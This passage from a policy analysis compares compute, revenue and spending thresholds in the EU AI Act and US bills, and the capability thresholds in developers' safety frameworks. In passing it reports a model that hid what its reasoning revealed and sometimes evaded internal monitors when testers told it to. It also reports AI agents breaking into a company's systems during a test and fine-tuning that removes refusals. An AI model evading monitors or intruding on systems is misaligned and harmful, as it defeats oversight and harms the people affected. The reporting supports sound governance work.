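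The relative threshold keeps the regulator's attention on the leaders, but it can exempt very capable models. In year 3, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP falls below the threshold. Because methods have improved, that model is as capable as one trained with 1.35 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in year 0, 135 times the compute of the largest training run at the time. A regulator could justify the exemption only if society had adapted just as fast, or if other rules covered the model.

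A relative threshold also makes planning difficult, because a rival's training run can change a company's legal duties. Erben and colleagues warn that companies would have a reason to announce or hide large runs to move the threshold. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which leading developers rarely publish.

Hooker prefers a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released, and would apply it to an index of several measures instead of compute alone. An index would go out of date less easily, but somebody would have to choose the weights. A percentile threshold is also flawed because releasing more small models can push unchanged models over it. If developers release 100 models in a year, the top tenth contains ten, but if they release another 900 smaller ones, it contains all of the original 100.

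Under a regular review, officials can consider the number of models covered, their test results and any gains in efficiency before choosing a new value. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year, together with continuous monitoring by the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. At fourfold growth a year, the compute used in the largest run doubles between reviews, so the regulator would have to allow for that growth in advance. Erben and colleagues also want regulators to publish non-binding forecasts of the threshold, so that companies do not discover new duties halfway through a training run, which often lasts two to six months.

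Developers could still time their training runs around the reviews, but the bigger difficulty in the EU is how long a change takes. The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the European Parliament and the member states have at least three months to object. If the threshold were reviewed every six months, at least half of that period would pass before a new one took effect.

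### How many models are above each threshold

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table compares their results with Epoch AI's counts of publicly available models from April 2025.

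| Threshold | Epoch AI's count, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The median forecast implies about three new models a month above 10<sup>25</sup>, with fewer at first and more later. A threshold set instead at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover 14 to 16 models each year on the median forecast, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

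The number of models that the EU must supervise could be higher or lower than forecast. Some Chinese and American models will never go on sale in Europe, and the Act may not cover every image or video generator. But Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, and the forecast leaves out companies that modify other developers' models. The forecast also relies on how developers allocated compute in the past. If they put more of it into running models than Kumar and Manning assumed, fewer models will cross either threshold.

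By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10<sup>25</sup> within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). This expectation fits the forecast of rapid growth, but it is not a count of actual models. Erben and colleagues mention higher projections of hundreds of models by 2026.

Raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> would roughly halve the number of models above it in 2028, to 81. That is still more than twice as many as were above the existing threshold in April 2025. If training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only 17 to 20 months of growth.

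### The EU's unfinished review

Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend 10<sup>26</sup>, although their study does not represent the Commission's position. They argue that 10<sup>25</sup> would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, but accept that it could be reasonable if the EU wanted to supervise a broader group.

Their proposed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would meet their own target only briefly. They want regulators to examine 10 to 20 models, but the threshold would have covered only two in April 2025 and, on the median forecast, would cover 81 by the end of 2028. The case for 10<sup>26</sup> therefore depends on the regular reviews they recommend along with it.

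In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties on developers began that August, as Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) report in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. France's economy ministry was trying to promote French AI companies such as Mistral. Germany also pushed for a higher threshold, and both governments wanted to reduce the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

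Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, also supported revising the threshold and wanted developers to be able to rebut the classification. The AI Act already lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Strengthening this provision would reduce the burden of false positives, which would weaken the main reason for raising the threshold.

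The Commission has been slow to decide. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities but placed the other criteria for systemic risk lower. Those criteria could help the Commission identify capable models that need little training compute, so postponing them leaves the EU more dependent on the compute threshold. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and national governments had urged one.

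When the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup>. The national governments' representatives on the AI Board met on 18 November and discussed recent technological developments, but Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions no new threshold. In early December the threshold was still the one negotiators had agreed three years earlier. Because of the period for objections, even a change adopted that month could not normally take effect before March 2027.

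## How laws combine compute with revenue, users and official judgement

Lawmakers usually combine a compute threshold with a second test, such as the developer's revenue, or let officials override it. Whether a law requires both tests to be met or only one can matter more than where it sets each threshold.

Suppose one test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly catches 30% of harmless ones, a second test misses 30% and wrongly catches 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. A law that applies only to models meeting both tests misses 44% of the dangerous models and catches 6% of the harmless ones, while a law that applies to models meeting either test misses 6% and catches 44%. The gap between the two laws would be smaller in practice, because the companies that train the largest models also tend to have the most money, so real tests overlap more. American legislators have mostly required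 models to meet both tests, which spares small firms, whereas the EU requires only one, which lets officials add models that the compute threshold misses.

An invented developer, Alder, illustrates the differences. Alder has trained one model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and sells access to it in Europe and the United States. Its revenue was $300 million last year and $400 million over the past three years. It spent $2 billion on AI research and development last year and $3 billion over the same three years, mostly with investors' money.

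### The EU: presumption, rebuttal and designation

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply only to models that can do a wide range of tasks, which is hard to check directly. The European Commission therefore uses a rough test of whether a model was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute. There are exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but a model trained with less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP can be if its abilities are unusually broad.

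Developers above this first threshold must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those who release a model as free and open-source software can skip most of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Alder's model is also at 20 times the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold above which Article 51 of the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Alder therefore has to notify the Commission, normally before the main training run. If its first estimate had been below the threshold, it would still have had to monitor its compute in case the total rose.

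Article 52 lets Alder argue, in the same notification, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Alder bears the burden of proof. Its best argument would be that the model is well behind the most advanced models, supported by actual or forecast test scores. The Commission makes this comparison at the time of notification, so a model that could not get an exemption one year might get one two years later without having changed. This corrects some of the false positives that a fixed compute threshold produces as the frontier advances. But it could also exempt a model that can still help someone make a weapon despite being behind the frontier.

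Alder cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk rather than as evidence that there is none. Alder's duties also continue while officials consider its arguments, so it cannot use weak arguments to delay compliance. If the Commission accepts the arguments, Alder must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially.

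Now take a second invented developer, Birch, whose model matches Alder's but took only 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek's R1. The Commission can designate Birch's model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
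- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- the model's abilities, including its test results and autonomy
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

The Act gives these criteria no weights, so the Commission must use its judgement when deciding on designation. Birch's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. Birch can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

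The guidelines leave a gap before designation. The legal condition for systemic risk is that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and compute only creates a presumption that it does. Read literally, Birch's model meets the condition as soon as it is that capable, and Birch owes the full duties. But the duty to notify depends on compute, so Birch does not have to tell anyone. The Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines name no designated model and no developer that has rebutted the presumption. Until the Commission uses these powers, the "or" in the EU's test gives people no protection in practice.

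Under the one-third rule, a company that modified Alder's model would become the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute, or about 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. With a fixed number, the same modification could exceed the threshold on a large model but not on a small one.

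That reasoning works for modifications that add general ability, but works badly when a company fine-tunes Alder's model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still act in such a case, because its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But companies will look at the one-third threshold, and would get no warning from it. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach that threshold, and expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models.

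### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, sets a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates services above it, which must then assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. To determine whether the law applies, officials must also decide how far a chatbot counts as a search engine, since it may search the web for some answers and not for others.

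A draft US statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly American users, averaged over a year. The draft adds together the users of similar products and of companies under common control, so a developer could not escape the threshold by splitting its chatbot into several brands. It counts people who log in or call the model through the developer's software interface, so it would poorly measure the reach of a model that people download and run on their own computers.

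Thresholds based on user numbers suit harms that grow with use. If one medical answer in a million seriously hurts someone, a chatbot that gives 45 million such answers a day hurts 45 people a day, while one that gives 45,000 hurts about one person every three weeks. With a biological weapon, however, a single user may be enough to cause the harm. User numbers are also unknown before release, when a developer can most easily fix the model or hold it back.

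### California, New York and Illinois: compute and revenue

*California SB 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Alder is in the lower tier. It must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But it does not have to publish a safety framework, define capability thresholds, or send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. With another $201 million of revenue, it would have to do all three from the following January, even if its model stayed the same.

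The test also lags because it uses last year's revenue. If Alder's revenue jumped to $3 billion in 2027, the company would stay in the lower tier until January 2028. The test counts all revenue, whether or not it comes from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained the same model as Alder would immediately be a large developer.

The legislators' findings state that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledge that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law. CCIA, a technology industry association, argues that small firms can already build risky models with abilities like those of large developers' models. This argument is sound, because a model's ability to design a pathogen does not depend on its developer's revenue. CCIA does have an interest in the matter, since its members include very large companies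 that would benefit if their smaller rivals faced the same rules.

California also sets a threshold for harm through its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Ten separate attacks that each killed ten people would not count, because the deaths are not added together across incidents. The law sets no minimum probability, so a developer has to decide whether a one-in-10,000 chance is "material".

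The threshold for reporting incidents can also be high. If someone steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the developer has to report it as a theft only if it leads to death or injury, by which point the report is too late to prevent that harm.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act measured a developer's size by its spending on compute. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). At the 2024 rental price of about $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Alder's model would have cost about $140 million, so Alder would have faced the full duties. The first version also included some models distilled from a frontier model, so it could have applied to certain capable models trained with little compute.

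An amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amended text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) moves Alder to the lower tier and no longer mentions distillation in its definition of a frontier model.

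The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The law exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research, however much compute they use.

Illinois has adopted the same two tests. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July 2026, and it also takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor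 checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with very lenient capability thresholds could pass if it kept to them.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This helps to explain why the three states' tests are so similar. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the start-up advocacy group Engine, warns that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build products on them. A revenue test exempts those companies from the paperwork, but a supplier may still delay or restrict a model they rely on.

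None of these laws contains a one-third rule. A company is a frontier developer in California only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company could apparently modify Alder's model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and remain outside California's law, while the EU would treat that company as the provider of a new model.

California's thresholds may change, because from January 2027 its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates to the legislature. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does fairly well on all three criteria. But the department also has to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, and a fixed compute threshold will not stay there for long.

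### Congress: revenue and spending

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried two different combinations. Their June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), required more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $50 million in yearly revenue even for the lower tier. A company with less revenue would not have counted as a frontier developer, whatever it had trained. The upper tier began at $500 million, as in California, so Alder would have been in the lower tier.

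The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), introduced in July 2026, adds a spending test. A large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, those figures rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. Under this test Alder now counts as large, so it would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. A spending test suits companies that spend investors' money long before they earn much revenue.

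Requiring both high spending and high revenue still leaves a gap. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion over three years but earned only $40 million would not count as large, let alone very large. A company that keeps its best models for its own research instead of selling them could be in this position. The definition of AI spending also includes security and evaluation, so a developer spending just under $1 billion could cross the threshold by testing its models more thoroughly.

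For very large developers, the bill adds a judgement about risk itself. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This limits risk without setting a fixed number. If an assessor valued a model's benefits at 1,000 lives saved, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 500 million people would pass, because it comes to 500 expected deaths. The bill's definition, taken alone, would not require the developer to reduce that risk further, whereas a British nuclear operator would also have to remove any risk it could remove at little cost.

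The bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and aim to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If better training methods made models dangerous at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the official could not include those models without a new act of Congress. The bill does improve on California's rules for incidents by requiring developers to treat any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt.

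### Anthropic's draft and Sacks's objection

Anthropic has proposed a policy framework with a lower compute threshold. It would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Because a company has to meet only one of the two financial conditions, Alder qualifies through its research spending even though its revenue is too low.

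In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The threshold is about a hundredth of the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. On 30 November Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

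Sacks is right about a compute threshold used alone, because many start-ups can afford a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the number of models above that level is growing quickly. But his objection largely fails against Anthropic's framework, which combines compute with company thresholds. A start-up that spent $20 million training a model and earned $10 million from it would be far below both company thresholds. Whether a bill threatens start-ups therefore depends much more on the test it adds to compute than on whether its compute threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

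Safety advocates, by contrast, argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

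Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft took its harm threshold directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". His comments on thresholds concern the amount of harm, not the compute figure that Sacks disputed. The AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and considers the harm threshold too high. He describes it as a compromise between worried people, who want it lower, and the industry, which wants it higher.

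Copying the number was a mistake even if it works well in California, because a threshold that works for triggering disclosure can be far too high as a condition for emergency action. California uses it to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on, so crossing it mostly leads to paperwork. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that the threat was that large before it could stop a model. A model that seemed about to cause 40 deaths would be outside both definitions. Its developer could leave that risk out of a report in California, and the government could not use the draft's new power to block the model.

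### Research spending in California's SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in California in December 2026. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and spent more than $1 billion, including compute and staff pay, on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months. From April 2027, the bill would limit the percentage of their compute that these developers could use for such research. They would also have to wait before using a new model to speed up their own AI research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the waiting period. From July 2027, a state office could impose other limits on the pace of AI progress.

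Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and disclose that they advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, which also sponsored SB 53. But they describe several ways around the bill. For example, a company could do its research with a new model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without waiting, because models below that level are exempt from both restrictions. They think training methods have probably improved enough for such a model to beat the older, larger models that the company could still use during the waiting period.

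The spending test has a similar loophole because it counts only research on models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Alder spent $2 billion last year, so the bill would apply to it. If Alder moved $1.1 billion of that work to smaller models, only $900 million would count and the bill would no longer apply. Alder could also let an independent start-up use its model for AI research and benefit from the start-up's discoveries. Developers could choose how to measure their compute, and independent checks of their reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limit on research took effect.

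These loopholes matter more in SB 27 than they would in a disclosure law. Many companies might redesign a model to avoid a limit on their research, but few would do so to avoid writing a report. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. Removing it would make the bill depend less on a compute threshold, and a spending test could still exempt small firms.

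The table compares how each law or proposal would treat Alder.

| Law or proposal | How it combines the tests | Result for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP unless rebutted, or designation | Full systemic-risk duties |
| California, New York and Illinois | Above 10<sup>26</sup>; upper tier also needs revenue above $500 million | Lower tier: basic reports and incident notices |
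| House draft, June 2026 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> and revenue above $50 million; upper tier above $500 million | Lower tier |
| H.R. 9925 | Above 10<sup>26</sup>; higher tiers also need both revenue and AI spending | Middle tier: framework and yearly audit |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10<sup>25</sup>, and either AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion | Covered |
| California SB 27 | Above 10<sup>25</sup> and frontier research spending above $1 billion | Limits on research |

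Birch's equally capable model took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, which is below every compute threshold in the table. Only the EU's designation power could bring it under one of these laws.

### Rules for models and rules for companies

Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further and proposes basing frontier regulation mainly on the company. The rules would cover a developer based on, for example, its total yearly spending on AI research or compute, and would often concern its procedures instead of any particular model. Rules for models and for particular uses would keep a smaller role.

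A test based on a company's yearly spending avoids several problems with counting compute model by model. That spending includes compute that a small model's total leaves out, such as failed experiments, long reasoning after release and the training of a larger model that taught the small one. It also stays the same if the company spreads its work over many models.

Rules that apply to companies also suit dangers that arise before release. A developer might use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, and the model could escape the developer's control or someone could steal it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models generally apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines extend them to some internal uses, such as processes essential to a service that the company sells. California's law directly requires large developers to assess the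 risks of internal use.

But spending is an even less direct measure of danger than compute. A company with a small budget and a good training method can build a capable model, and a spending test would miss it just as a compute test would. Rules for companies also stop controlling a model once it leaves the company. If Alder published its model's weights, its internal procedures would not restrain someone who downloaded them. A rule for models can at least apply to the next company that modifies and releases the model, although the EU's one-third rule leaves out most such companies.

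Company tests also need protection against evasion. Most of these laws count affiliates, so a developer can't avoid a threshold by dividing its revenue among subsidiaries, but it could still pay an independent firm to do the work. Officials would also need to inspect accounts and decide whether a shared data centre or an engineer's salary counts as spending on AI research. For a foreign developer, that could be as difficult as checking a training run.

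Whether a threshold should measure the company or the model depends on the duty. Security against theft, whistleblower protection and internal risk management concern the whole company, so it makes sense to assign these duties by company size. Tests before release concern a particular model and should be required based on its likely abilities. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends compute as a first filter, combined with exemptions, several tiers and more than one definition.

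How lawmakers combine the tests should also depend on what the duty costs. Notifying a regulator is cheap, so a law could reasonably require it of any developer that crosses a threshold for compute or spending, or whose model matches the leaders on agreed tests. An audit costs much more, and requiring it only of large companies with large models would spare firms that cannot afford one. California and New York sensibly require both company size and model size for their more expensive duties. But even their basic reporting duties depend on compute alone, and neither state gives an official the power to add a model like Birch's to those covered.

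## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A capability threshold could cover a model like Birch's because it depends on what the model can do, however little compute was used to train it. Developers set most existing capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies that had published such a framework since the 2024 Seoul summit.

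### From a described danger to a decision

A framework starts from a description of how a disaster could happen. One worry is that a few people with some scientific training may want to cause mass deaths but lack the skill to make a biological weapon. The company defines a capability threshold by what a model would have to do to supply that skill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

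Developers cannot test whether a model helps people make a weapon by asking volunteers to make one, so they use proxies. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists trials of how much the model helps people plan to acquire a weapon, probing by experts, questions about virology, and attempts to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

Developers also want a warning before a model reaches the threshold. An earlier Anthropic policy used software tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model could not do a wide range of these tasks on its own, Anthropic considered that enough to conclude that it could not automate AI research.

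Anthropic also once had a numerical safety margin. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still had only about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. Effective compute is a measure that combines extra computing power with better algorithms. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and it dropped the number because nobody could predict abilities that precisely. A sixfold margin also gives little time. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example in Anthropic's current policy, the margin lasts about ten months. If two years of that growth took one year, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the margin would last about five months.

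Developers' frameworks specify who judges whether a model has reached a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision and report it to the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The result may be stronger safeguards, a restricted release, a delay or a halt. OpenAI has two levels for each danger. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

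### The thresholds at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still the newest on Anthropic's website on 2 December. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Known weapons: significant help for people with basic training. Novel weapons: replaces the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need | High: meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
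| Cyber attack | None in this policy | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

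The three companies set fairly similar thresholds for known biological weapons but much more divergent ones for AI research. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would be well past its threshold, while OpenAI might still be below Critical.

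Google's thresholds for biology and cyberattacks depend partly on harm, so its staff have to estimate both how many people would misuse a model and how much it would help them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are closer to pure tests of a model's ability, so they are easier to check, but they leave the link to harm mostly unstated.

A threshold for "help" also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each new model with the previous one, find a small increase every time and never cross its threshold.

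### Acting on proof or on doubt

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if at least half of novices using it could write a workable plan for a dangerous experiment. It recruits 40 novices and 16 succeed, a rate of 40% with an exact 95% confidence interval of 25% to 57%. The true rate may well be below half, but the company cannot rule out a rate of half or more. It would therefore add the safeguards if it requires proof that the model is safe, but not if it acts only on proof that the model is dangerous.

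With 40 participants, the company that waits for proof would act only after at least 27 successes, while the more cautious one would act after 14, so they would make opposite decisions on any result from 14 to 26. With 400 participants, they would disagree only if the success rate were between about 45% and 55%. A larger trial would not help, though, if the test were a poor stand-in for the real danger.

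Acting on doubt produces more false positives, which is a reasonable price when the safeguard is only a filter on questions about pathogens.

The two best-known decisions of 2025 were both based on doubt about whether a model had reached a threshold. At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the company had to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. In May 2025 it could not make that case for Claude Opus 4's biology capabilities, so it released the model under its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, without having concluded that the model was dangerous. These safeguards include programs that screen conversations for weapons-related content, exemptions for trusted users, and tighter security against theft.

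In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run programs, as High capability in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and described the rating as a precaution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had already set out its preparations that June, as its models approached the threshold.

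Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes a less useful guide as models improve, because eventually a company can rule out very little. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI research threshold, but wrote that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced its whole policy. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary, the new version puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

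Anthropic's later decisions seem more like best guesses. It judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty". Under the 2025 policy, the company would have had to decide whether it could still rule out that the model had reached the threshold, given that much uncertainty.

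### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. At that level, a model can attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

By 1 September OpenAI had resolved its doubts and reached a finding, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led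 tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. Only part of the delay came from the threshold. During an earlier test, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer.

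OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity, even if they haven't confirmed that the alert is real.

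OpenAI applied a looser standard when it decided to release Astra, concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without giving a number for the risk that remains. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The case for release therefore depends heavily on other safeguards, such as filters, account checks and monitoring. Monitoring had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try.

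An outside test later supported the rating. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. However, the institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. It considers the result consistent with a Critical rating for both models. The institute ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the result is not evidence of how well they work.

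### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic reached one of its own thresholds in November 2026, after months of disagreement about whether it already had. One way to meet its AI research threshold requires three things. The company must observe or expect AI progress at double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

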